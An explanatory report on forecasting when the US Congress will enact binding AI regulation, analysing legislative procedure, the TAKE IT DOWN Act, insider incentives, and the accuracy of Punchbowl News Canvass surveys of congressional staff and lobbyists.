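# Forecasting when the United States will pass binding AI regulation: what Washington insiders say and how far to trust them

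## What is being forecast, and who counts as an insider

Forecasts of federal AI regulation are estimates of whether, and by what date, the United States Congress will enact laws that bind the people who build or use artificial intelligence. Much of the evidence for them comes from insiders, meaning lawmakers and people whose work gives them regular direct contact with lawmakers or their staff. Congressional aides, lobbyists, White House advisers and think-tank staff hear things that newspapers never report, but most of them also have some stake in what others believe about a bill's chances. A remark such as "Congress will act next year" is hard to score without knowing what "act" means, what sort of law would count, and how much of the process the speaker can see.

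### Four events with four dates

"Passing a law" can mean any of four events: one chamber passes a bill, the bill becomes law, the law's duties take effect, or an agency or prosecutor enforces them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes, has gone through all four, and the dates are far apart.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, and had to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The Senate passed it unanimously on February 13, 2025, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act the next bipartisan US federal privacy AI law*. The House passed it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, a count given in AI Law Wiki's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The criminal ban took effect immediately,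 but websites and apps had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removing images within 48 hours of a valid request, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains.

Prosecutors won what they believe was the first conviction under the law on April 7, 2026, six weeks before the platforms' duties began, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that polices those duties, began enforcement in May, by which time it had sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 websites with "nudify" tools that they faced penalties of up to $53,088 per offense, the ABA Journal reported.

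Someone who in January 2025 expected the bill to be passed and in force within a year would have been right about its enactment but wrong about the removal duty, which is the part that binds companies. Forecasters usually predict enactment because it has one exact date. A plan that needs companies to change their behavior depends on the later dates when their duties take effect.

Confusing the first event with the second is the more serious mistake, because a bill can reach the first and never reach the second. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows at least four bills that had passed one chamber but had not become law as of August 3, 2026. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, in January. The House passed two bills to help small businesses learn about AI that same month, and the KIDS Act, a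 package that includes chatbot rules for minors, in June.

### Binding and ambitious measures

A binding AI measure is a federal statute that imposes enforceable duties or prohibitions aimed specifically at AI systems, their makers or their users. An ambitious AI measure is a binding measure that constrains the development of the most capable models, for example through licensing, mandatory outside testing, a power to halt a model, or a ban.

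Many pending bills would be binding but not ambitious. The GUARD Act would make chatbots verify users' ages. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give certain developers seven days to report specified events to the Commerce Department, but would not restrict which models they train. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is ambitious. According to Steptoe's summary, it would require the largest developers to retain a licensed outside assessor and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

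The TAKE IT DOWN Act is one of several borderline cases. It creates seven offenses, four of which concern "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images created or altered with AI or other technology. The Act counts as binding because those four offenses target a use of AI. But it only just qualifies, and it is far from ambitious, because a person who made the same fake in ordinary photo software would commit the same offense, and the Act places no requirements on the companies that build models.

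Other people define binding AI regulation differently, so they can disagree about whether Congress passed an AI law in 2025 even when they agree on the facts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked a crowd of forecasters whether a law regulating AI systems or their development would be enacted before January 1, 2026. Its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, are strict. Both chambers had to pass the law, and the president had to sign it or Congress had to override a veto. The text had to name AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect in 2025, but the question still resolved "No" because its background note treats the Act as a law about publishing content.

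Export controls on chips fall outside the definition. The RESTRICT Act, for instance, would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern, but its requirements apply to chip sellers, whatever the effect on foreign AI developers. Chip controls could arguably be included, because computing power limits which models anyone can train. A forecaster who wants to count them should say so in writing before making the forecast.

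Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, is harder to classify because people in Washington often mean this when they say "a federal AI law." *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would also put existing federal programs into statute. A law that only displaced state rules would not count as binding, because it would remove duties from AI companies and add none. The FRONTIER Act would count because it would replace the state rules it displaces with federal duties.

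Executive orders do not count because they are not statutes, and a new president can repeal them. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025) recounts that President Biden signed a very long order on AI, which Trump repealed immediately on returning to office. Voluntary accords are weaker still. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed one with Trump on September 29, 2026, covering the safety of the most capable models. It may change what companies do, but it creates no statutory duty.

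As of early December 2026, no federal law places binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law on Steptoe's August list, which does not cover all AI legislation. In September, Lau and colleagues report, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Lawmakers were nevertheless growing more willing to regulate, McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, though the path might not be quick. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). But Trump remains president, and any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light-touch regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

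### Who controls each step of a bill

Several groups handle a bill before it becomes law, and what an insider can know depends a good deal on which one they work for. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's research staff, describes the steps.

A bill goes first to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill. The chair's staff can therefore know early whether a bill will advance, while an aide to a sponsor on another committee may know little beyond what the sponsor hopes.

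A bill next needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. Most bills that get a vote go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Most of the others need a special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats and the minority four. Many bills that clear committee never reach the floor, and leadership aides are the people who could say which.

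The Senate is harder to predict. Its majority leader can propose a bill but has few tools to force it through. The quickest way to pass one is by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Warning the leader of an objection in advance is called a "hold". The slower way is to limit debate through a cloture vote, which requires a petition from 16 senators, a wait of two session days, and then the support of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a contested bill seldom reaches it without those 60 votes. A party with a narrow majority therefore needs senators from the other party, so forecasting whether a bill will pass the Senate is largely a matter of predicting what those senators will do. A single senator's office can also know of an objection that nobody else has heard about.

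Senate amendments usually do not have to relate to the bill they amend, so an AI provision can be added to an unrelated bill, such as the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. When that happens, the people negotiating the defense bill may know more than AI specialists about whether the provision will become law.

Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first's version. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, and for a few weeks the negotiators are the best informed people in the Capitol.

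The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in certain circumstances. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that overrides are rare enough that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. A small number of vetoes, such as the two that Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* lists for his second term, is therefore poor evidence that the veto is weak. White House advisers are best placed to predict what the president will do, but even their information can go out of date quickly. Trump signed the accord in September after calling AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

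A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The last chance to pass it is the lame duck, the session between a November election and the seating of the new Congress in January. Bills still pending when that session ends expire, and their sponsors have to start over.

Nobody sees every step a bill must clear to become law. Suppose a committee aide is 90% sure of a markup, and each of four later steps has a 50% chance if the one before it succeeds. The chance of a law is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Even if the aide is well informed and sincere, a listener can mistake the 90% for the chance of a law.

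### What insiders see, and what they gain

Insiders differ in both what they know and what they want. The incentives below are inferences from what each job rewards, and not every individual will follow them.

| Insider | Sees at first hand | May gain from "soon" | May gain from "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Their own vote, colleagues' private views | Press and cosponsors for their own bill | Cover for not acting |
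| Committee and leadership staff | Drafts, schedules, vote counts | Pressure on holdouts to bargain | Less lobbying on a bill the boss dislikes |
| Staff in members' own offices | One member's intentions | Attention for that member's bill | Fewer demands on a small staff |
| White House advisers | The president's position | Momentum for the administration's own text | Discouragement of bills the president opposes |
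| Company and trade lobbyists | Many offices, drafts in circulation | Budgets from worried clients | Calm clients, demoralized opponents |
| Advocacy groups | Friendly offices, coalition plans | Donations and morale | Support for state laws instead |
| Think-tank staff | Hearings, briefings for aides | An audience for their proposals | Support for leaving AI alone |

It can be hard to separate what insiders predict from what they want. The R Street Institute piece, by a witness who had testified at three congressional hearings on AI, predicts that narrow measures have the best chance in the short term and also recommends that AI policy be incremental. That overlap does not make the prediction wrong, and a skeptic can check the argument for it. Broad privacy legislation failed despite support in both parties because lawmakers disagreed about preemption and liability, and AI bills raise the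 same disputes. The piece also concedes that even short-term congressional action is difficult to forecast. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise both expects the veto to restrain the new Congress and welcomes the opening for light regulation.

Company leaders change their positions on regulation as the politics change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate AI in May 2023. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The R Street Institute piece links the change in part to the new administration and describes a similar shift among lawmakers. The 2023 hearing included proposals for licensing and audits, while the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Even an accurate report of the mood at the 2023 hearing would have been a poor basis for predicting the mood two years later.

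### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

One tool for checking insiders' forecasts against events is the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past and serves as a starting estimate. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* counts 2,576 presidential vetoes between 1789 and 2019, of which Congress overrode 111, or 4.3%. A newer tally in Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents*, 112 of 2,596 by December 2024, gives the same rate. But when the Congressional Research Service (2019) counts only from 1961, the rate is 15.5%, or 38 of 245.

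The set of past cases behind a base rate is its reference class, and here the choice of class more than triples the answer. Part of the gap arises because the long count includes pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. A president makes a pocket veto by leaving a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A lobbyist who gives each of 20 bills a 30% chance is well calibrated if about six of them pass. If only one does, the lobbyist overestimates bills' chances. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a bill with a 30% chance may pass or fail.

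The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's final forecast gave a 1% chance of a law before 2026. No law met the question's criteria by then, so that forecast scores (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and one of 50% would have scored 0.25.

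The score penalizes people who say "never" surprisingly little. Suppose a law passes in the tenth year of waiting. A forecaster who said 0% every year averages (9 × 0 + 1) / 10, which is 0.100. One who said 10% every year averages (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10, which is 0.090. The two look almost equally good, even though the first gave the law no chance of passing in the year it did.

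## What congressional staff and lobbyists said about AI bills, 2023 to 2026

The Canvass is one of the few repeated records of what insiders expect from Congress on AI. It is a pair of anonymous surveys by Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, and LSG, a firm formerly called Locust Street Group. One covers senior congressional staff, and the other covers K Street, meaning Washington's lobbyists, trade associations and policy groups. Between September 2023 and April 2026, the share of respondents who thought Congress likely to pass some kind of AI bill stayed between 10% and 25%, excluding questions about chip exports. Because the surveys covered different people and different bills, these figures don't show that expectations held steady. They also measure how many respondents thought a bill likely to pass, not the bill's chance of passing.

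### Respondents and questions

Punchbowl News created the staff survey to learn what senior aides advise their bosses, what they hear in private and what they expect to happen (Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman, *The Canvass' "Year in Review"*, 2021). By the end of 2021, 245 Republican and 201 Democratic aides had signed up. The K Street survey was running by April 2022 (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass 2022 Year In Review*, 2022). In 2025 LSG surveyed each group five times, not counting a joint special edition in January (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass 2025*, 2025).

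The respondents are volunteers, not a random sample. Punchbowl News invites senior staff and K Street leaders to join its "Canvass pool" (Nawaguna, *Highlights from a year of polling Capitol Hill and K Street*, 2025), and some of them answer each survey. Turnout varies. *A Capitol Hill Tracking Poll on the True Issues Driving Washington* (Punchbowl News, 2024) reports 118 staff respondents in February 2024, while the November 2025 survey had 85.

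Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) reports that 41 of those 85 worked for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with 63 in the House and 22 in the Senate. About half had at least ten years in Congress. Chiefs of staff made up 37%, communications directors 23%, legislative directors 11%, and staff directors, who usually run committee staffs, 7%. The survey therefore reached few of the committee aides who tend to know early whether a bill will advance.

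The K Street respondents were more experienced. Of the 187 people in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street March 2026* (2026), 71% had worked in their profession for more than 20 years. Lobbying firms employed 36%, corporations 24%, trade associations 18% and think tanks 2%. LSG grouped these respondents by the party they usually vote for, and staff by the party of the office they work in.

Anonymity removes some of the reasons to exaggerate, since a lobbyist can't impress clients with an answer nobody can trace. But it also prevents outsiders from following one respondent's forecasts over time, so they can only check the accuracy of the group as a whole.

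In November 2025 LSG asked staff how likely it was that Congress "will pass legislation addressing each of the following in 2026", and listed ten topics, including "preemption of state AI rules". Staff could answer very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, very unlikely or "I don't know". Punchbowl News usually publicizes only the sum of the two "likely" answers for each bill.

This wording is looser than the resolution criteria of a forecasting question. "Pass" refers only to Congress, so a respondent who expected Congress to pass a bill and the president to veto it could still answer "likely". "Addressing" is also broad, since a law directing a federal agency to draft voluntary AI standards would address AI standards without binding anyone.

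### Answers about AI bills

In September 2023, LSG asked staff its broadest AI question, and 13% thought Congress was likely to pass "artificial intelligence (AI) regulation" that year, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. The survey ran from September 5 to 22, as Marijuana Moment's *Just 13 Percent Of Top Capitol Hill Staffers Think Marijuana Banking Bill* (2023) noted, so Congress had little more than three months left in the year. K Street respondents were asked about a longer period, the 118th Congress, which lasted until January 2025. Punchbowl News (2023) reported in December that 21% of them expected that Congress to act on AI. Both groups had consistently predicted that it would not pass AI regulation, according to Punchbowl News' *2023 Year in Review* (2023).

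The record then has a gap, because staff rated no AI bills in the June or September 2024 editions of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*.

After AI returned to the list, its label kept changing. In October 2025, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2025) asked lobbyists to rate the chances of an "AI package". A month later, staff rated the preemption of state AI rules. In January 2026, *The Canvass K Street* asked about "AI standards", and LSG repeated the item in March. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked staff about a "federal AI framework". By then that phrase had a fairly specific meaning in Washington. In March, President Trump had asked Congress for a framework that would override state AI laws and keep some safeguards, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described its odds as long.

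The table gives the share of respondents who answered "likely". A dash means that Punchbowl News did not give the figure alongside the result.

| Survey | Group | Number | Measure and period | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Staff | – | AI regulation, 2023 | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| Late 2023 | K Street | – | Action on AI, 118th Congress | 21% | – | – |
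| October 2025 | K Street | 242 | AI package, 2025 | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| November 2025 | Staff | 85 | Preemption of state AI rules, 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| November 2025 | Staff | 85 | Semiconductor export limits, 2026 | 23% | 15% | 30% |
| January 2026 | K Street | 173 | AI standards, "in 2025" | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| January 2026 | K Street | 173 | AI chip export controls, "in 2025" | 42% | 43% | 41% |
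| March 2026 | K Street | 187 | AI standards, 2026 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| March 2026 | K Street | 187 | AI chip export controls, 2026 | 29% | 26% | 32% |
| April 2026 | Staff | – | Federal AI framework, 119th Congress | 11% | 5% | 18% |

The January 2026 slide has the words "in 2025", a year that was already over. The wording is probably left over from an earlier slide, because all twelve bills on the January slide reappear in the March 2026 questionnaire, which has the right year. If the respondents saw the same error, they had to guess which period LSG meant.

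None of these items exactly matches the definition of a binding AI measure. "AI regulation" comes closest, while preemption alone and export controls fall outside the definition. No item specifically mentions an ambitious measure such as licensing or a power to halt a model. Such a law would presumably count as AI regulation or AI standards, so a consistent respondent can't rate it as more likely than the broader category. The surveys therefore give at most a rough upper limit on the odds of ambitious measures.

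Respondents were much more hopeful about a bill to protect children online. In the four surveys from November 2025 to April 2026, between 40% and 52% thought one was likely to pass. Some of these bills, such as the KIDS Act, contain rules for chatbots, so a staffer who expects no federal AI framework could still expect a law that imposes duties on some AI companies.

### Why the figures do not form a series

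Most of the changes in these percentages from one row to the next coincide with a change in the group, the bill or the deadline, so they don't establish that hopes for AI legislation rose until late 2025 and then collapsed.

The choice of group may matter a lot. In March 2026, 8% of K Street respondents thought a second reconciliation bill likely in 2026. (Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority.) In April, 76% of staff thought such a bill likely to pass in the 119th Congress, which ends within days of the end of 2026, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Events between the surveys may explain much of the difference, or staff may have known about plans that lobbyists had not heard of. Either way, given a 68-point difference on one bill, it is unsafe to conclude that opinion was stable because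 the figure was 10% on K Street in March and 11% among staff in April.

The deadlines also differ, although respondents seem to have paid them little attention. In October 2025, with less than three months of the year left, 18% of K Street respondents thought an AI package was likely. In January 2026, presumably with a whole year ahead, 21% thought AI standards were likely. If the two labels meant roughly the same thing, the extra nine months should have raised the figure by more than three points. Perhaps many respondents were giving their general impression of how AI legislation was faring in Congress.

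The answer options may have changed too. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023) includes a row for "neither/I don't know" in its September 2023 results for a question about a government shutdown. The November 2025 questions about bills allowed "I don't know" but no neutral answer. If the older questions about bills had a neutral option, some people who would otherwise have picked a side could have chosen it, lowering the share who answered "likely".

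The closest thing to a fair comparison is between January and March 2026, when LSG asked K Street lobbyists about the same two AI items. "AI standards" fell 11 points, from 21% to 10%, and AI chip export controls fell 13, from 42% to 29%. All twelve bills that appeared in both surveys fell, by 15.5 points on average. Lobbyists had become gloomier about Congress in general, and there is no sign in the surveys that AI bills lost more ground than others.

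With only 85 staffers in the sample, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random. The most recent AI figure is also from April 2026, before the AI safety alarm in September and the midterm elections.

### From verbal answers to probabilities

Reports on The Canvass tend to describe respondents who called a bill likely to pass as saying that it will pass. In November 2025, 15% of staff thought a cryptocurrency market structure bill was very likely to pass and 41% thought it somewhat likely. Shania Shelton, writing in the same newsletter as Nawaguna, reported that 56% said it would pass. The slides in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) similarly describe nearly half of respondents as believing Congress will pass a farm bill, though only 6% thought it very likely.

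A more serious mistake is to treat the share itself as a probability. If every staffer surveyed gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, the share answering "likely" will be zero. If they all give it a 60% chance, the share will be 100%. The share measures how many respondents think a bill's chance is better than even, which can be far from the average chance they give it.

One way to estimate that average is to assign a probability to each answer, multiply it by the share who chose the answer, add up the results and divide by the total share who gave an opinion. In the November 2025 survey, 4% thought preemption very likely to pass, 21% somewhat likely, 48% somewhat unlikely and 22% very unlikely. The other 5% did not know and drop out. If the four answers mean 90%, 65%, 30% and 5%, the average is:

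(0.90 × 4 + 0.65 × 21 + 0.30 × 48 + 0.05 × 22) / 95 = 34%

Lower values are just as defensible. If the answers mean 85%, 60%, 20% and 3%, the result is:

(0.85 × 4 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.20 × 48 + 0.03 × 22) / 95 = 28%

Both figures are above the 25% who answered "likely". About five of the nearly seven points between them come from the probability assigned to "somewhat unlikely", because almost half of the staff chose that answer. Whether those staff meant one chance in three or one in five affects the result more than what the few optimists meant by "very likely".

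The next table applies the same two sets of values to other items for which Punchbowl News published all the answers.

| Item | Answered "likely" | Average with higher values | Average with lower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI rules (staff, November 2025) | 25% | 34% | 28% |
| Semiconductor export limits (staff, November 2025) | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| AI chip export controls (K Street, March 2026) | 29% | 36% | 29% |
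| AI standards (K Street, March 2026) | 10% | 23% | 17% |
| Kids online protection (K Street, March 2026) | 45% | 43% | 37% |

More than four times as many people answered "likely" for children's online protection as for AI standards, but its average probability was only about twice as high. Comparing only the shares would overstate how differently insiders rated the two bills.

Assigning percentages to these answers works least well for bills that hardly anyone expects to pass. In March 2026, 72% of K Street respondents thought immigration legislation very unlikely and 24% thought it somewhat unlikely. The same percentages still give it a chance of 8% to 12%, which is probably more than most of them meant. If "somewhat unlikely" means only 10% and "very unlikely" 1%, the estimate for AI standards falls to about 11%. A reasonable range for what K Street believed about AI standards in March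 is therefore 11% to 23%, and the responses are too vague to narrow it. Asking respondents for a percentage would avoid the guesswork, but how often their beliefs prove right would still have to be checked separately.

### The party gap

In November 2025, 38% of Republican staff thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules, compared with 11% of Democratic staff. That is only about 17 Republicans and four or five Democrats, but chance alone would rarely produce a 27-point gap even in groups this small. Using the two sets of values above, the average Republican put the chance at 35% to 42% and the average Democrat at 20% to 27%, so the real disagreement is closer to 15 points than to 27.

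Wishful thinking is an obvious possible explanation, since a Republican president wanted a federal law that would override the states. Canvass respondents seem prone to it on some subjects. In June 2024, 86% of Democratic staff but 13% of Republican staff expected the Democrats to win that year's presidential election, according to Punchbowl News. Inside knowledge seems unlikely to explain so wide a split.

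However, insiders often predict legislative outcomes they don't want. In September 2023, 63% of congressional staff said their boss thought it important for the Congress then in session to prioritize legislation on AI risks, but only 13% thought AI regulation was likely that year. In March 2026, 71% of K Street respondents wanted Congress to be the main regulator of AI and only 2% wanted no regulation, but just 10% thought Congress was likely to pass AI standards. In the same survey, Republicans were three times as likely as Democrats to expect an extension of the health insurance tax credits that Democrats had been fighting for.

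A better clue is that the gap extends well beyond AI. Republican staff were more optimistic than Democratic staff about all ten topics in the November 2025 survey, by an average of 19 points. The gap on preemption was only eight points above that average, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. In September 2023, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the White House, Democratic staff were more optimistic about six of eleven bills, including AI regulation, and Republican staff about four. People seem to think Congress is more likely to pass almost anything when their own party is in charge.

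That confidence may rest on real information. Republicans controlled both chambers in November 2025, so their aides were more likely to hear what the leadership planned to bring to a vote. The K Street results fit this explanation. In January 2026, lobbyists were about as optimistic overall as the staff had been in November, but the average gap between the parties was only four points. Lobbyists of both parties talk to many of the same offices, whereas a Democratic aide seldom hears what Republicans discuss among themselves. The smaller gap could also mean that lobbyists are less partisan than people who work for politicians.

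People who work close to a subject can still misjudge it. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged the opinions of their own members' constituents. The study did not cover predictions about bills, but knowing what constituents think is a basic part of a congressional office's work.

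Some of the gap may come from how the items were worded. The October 2025 K Street survey had ten items, and Republicans were more optimistic about nine of them. The exception was the "AI package", which 19% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought likely. That phrase is so vague that respondents could have had in mind whatever AI bill they thought most plausible. "Preemption of state AI rules" and "federal AI framework" suggested proposals that the White House favored. A Democrat might have judged the framework by the Democratic votes it would need in the Senate, while a Republican might have counted a few preemption clauses in a larger bill as a success.

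The published figures can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because they don't show what each respondent wanted, knew or understood by the question. Using only the Republican answers because that party was in charge assumes that its optimism was well informed, while averaging the two parties assumes that both were equally well informed. This choice changes the estimate for preemption in 2026 by about seven points, roughly as much as the choice between the two sets of values.

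## How accurate the same insiders have been

The people who answer The Canvass have been better at judging which bills Congress will pass than when it will pass them. In September 2023, most senior staff expected laws on aviation and aid to Ukraine by the end of the year, and both passed the following spring. The staff also overwhelmingly expected a government shutdown that never happened. The record is short, and some of the scores depend heavily on what counts as passing a bill.

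### Two shutdown forecasts

Parts of the federal government shut down when Congress misses a deadline to fund them. Congressional staff ought to be good at forecasting shutdowns, because they work for the people who will cast the votes and the deadline is usually close.

In September 2023, 92% of these insiders, including 92% in each party, thought a shutdown was likely before January 2024, according to Punchbowl News. The survey closed on September 22, eight days before funding was due to run out. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, then turned to Democrats to pass a short-term funding bill, which prevented a shutdown, and Congress avoided one again later that fall. If the 92% is treated as a probability, its Brier score is 0.85, close to the worst possible score of 1.

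The staff did better in 2025. Punchbowl News reported that 56% thought in February that a shutdown was likely that year, and 79% thought so by September. The shutdown came that fall and lasted 43 days, according to Nawaguna. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.04.

In February 2025, 76% of Democratic staff expected a shutdown, compared with 37% of Republican staff. A funding bill needed some votes from the Democratic minority in the Senate, so Democratic aides may have known how willing their party was to withhold them. Or the aides may just have had a low opinion of the Republican leadership.

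Large majorities therefore expected a shutdown in the fall of both 2023 and 2025, and they were more united in 2023, when they were wrong. The 2023 warnings may have helped prevent a shutdown by frightening party leaders into a deal, but the 2025 warnings did not prevent one.

The survey's publisher has judged its respondents generously. In its review of the year, Punchbowl News (2023) called their predictions "spot-on". It credited lobbyists with expecting a debt limit deal and an ineffective Congress, but did not mention the 92%. Its annual review two years later prominently featured the correct shutdown forecast. Checking how often insiders are right therefore requires going back to the original surveys.

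### The bills expected in 2023

Staff in the September 2023 survey also said how likely they thought Congress was to pass legislation on eleven subjects "this year". The table compares their answers with what Congress had done by the end of 2023 and by the end of its term in January 2025.

| Subject | Answered "likely" | By the end of 2023 | By January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reauthorization | 82% | Temporary extensions | Full law, May 2024 |
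| Increased Pentagon funding | 79% | Defense bill, but no full-year appropriation | Appropriation, March 2024 |
| Increased Ukraine funding | 73% | No | Law, April 2024 |
| Farm bill reauthorization | 61% | Temporary extension | Another extension |
| Increased border security funding | 61% | No | Appropriation, March 2024 |
| China competition | 43% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Rail safety | 20% | No | No |
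| AI regulation | 13% | No | No |
| Banking for the marijuana industry | 13% | No | No |
| Prescription drug and insulin prices | 10% | No | No |
| Credit Card Competition Act | 3% | No | No |

"China competition" is too vague to score because dozens of provisions could qualify in any year. Pentagon funding is a borderline case. The annual defense bill that President Biden signed in December 2023 authorized more military spending, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress did not appropriate the money for the full year until March 2024.

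If the defense bill counts, one of the ten remaining items passed on time. Treating each share as a probability, the average Brier score is:

(0.6724 + 0.0441 + 0.5329 + 0.3721 + 0.3721 + 0.0400 + 0.0169 + 0.0169 + 0.0100 + 0.0009) / 10 = 0.21

Someone who knew nothing about the bills and gave each of them a 5% chance would have scored 0.09. Choosing 5% relies on hindsight, because it would have been a strangely low guess for bills prominent enough to be in the survey. But any single figure from zero to 44%, applied to all ten items, would have scored better than the staff did.

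The definition of "pass" matters much more. Congress extended the existing aviation programs for a few months at a time and the farm programs for a year, and a lenient judge could call an extension a reauthorization. The next table shows how the scores change with the rules.

| What counts as passing | Items passed | Staff | 5% for every item | 30% for every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023, including the defense bill | 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
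| By the end of 2023, excluding the defense bill | 0 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| By the end of 2023, including the defense bill and extensions | 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| By January 2025, excluding extensions | 4 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The lenient count in the third row, on which the staff beat both rivals, is hard to defend. In Washington, a reauthorization normally means a new law lasting several years, and Congress passes an extension when it can't agree on one. In December 2023, Punchbowl News itself wrote that Congress "had to settle for short-term extensions" on aviation.

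The shares are also not probabilities, and they tend to be more extreme than the average chance respondents had in mind. LSG's slides do not split the 2023 answers into "very" and "somewhat" likely, so only a rough correction is possible. If everyone who answered "likely" meant 70% and everyone else meant 20%, the chance for aviation falls from 82% to 61% and the chance for the credit card bill rises from 3% to about 22%. The average score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, which is still worse than the score from giving every bill a 30% chance.

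The ten bills are also not independent tests, because they all lost floor time at once. Hard-line Republicans removed McCarthy in early October, less than two weeks after the survey closed, and the House spent three weeks without a speaker. Many insiders had foreseen his removal. In February 2023, 60% of staff told LSG that McCarthy would lose the job before that Congress ended, as did 69% of K Street respondents in January. Many of them correctly expected it to happen within seven to twelve months. Perhaps different people answered in September, or perhaps the same people didn't consider how losing the speaker would affect the bills.

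### What will pass, and when

The last row of the table is the best evidence that staff know more about what will pass than about when. It shows how their forecasts for 2023 would have scored if the deadline had been a year later. Their score improves from 0.21 to 0.08, far better than anyone could do by giving every bill the same probability. Four of the five items that most staff thought likely had become law by January 2025, and none of the five they thought least likely had.

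The delays were fairly short. Biden signed the aviation law on May 16, 2024, four and a half months late, after Congress passed four temporary extensions (Congressional Research Service, *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*, 2024). He signed the aid for Ukraine and Israel on April 24 (The White House, 2024).

It had been reasonable to expect quick aid to Ukraine in 2023. Congress had passed four emergency measures for Ukraine in 2022, in March, May, September and December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs (SFOPS) Supplemental Funding*. But Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and many of them opposed more aid. The Service's *FY2024 National Security Supplemental Funding* reports that when the Senate passed a new package, the House declined to take it up. After House leaders brought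 their own versions to the floor on April 20, 2024, the bill became law in four days. A majority for the aid had probably existed for months, but staff could not predict when House leaders would allow a vote.

Staff were more cautious about the date by November 2023. When asked whether Congress would eventually act, with no year-end deadline, 78% expected border security funding and 64% expected more aid for Ukraine. Both forecasts were right if the ordinary spending law of March 2024 counts as border funding. The border forecast was wrong if respondents had in mind the deal then being negotiated to combine the two issues, which collapsed in February 2024. Scoring border funding as a failure would raise the staff's January 2025 score only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10.

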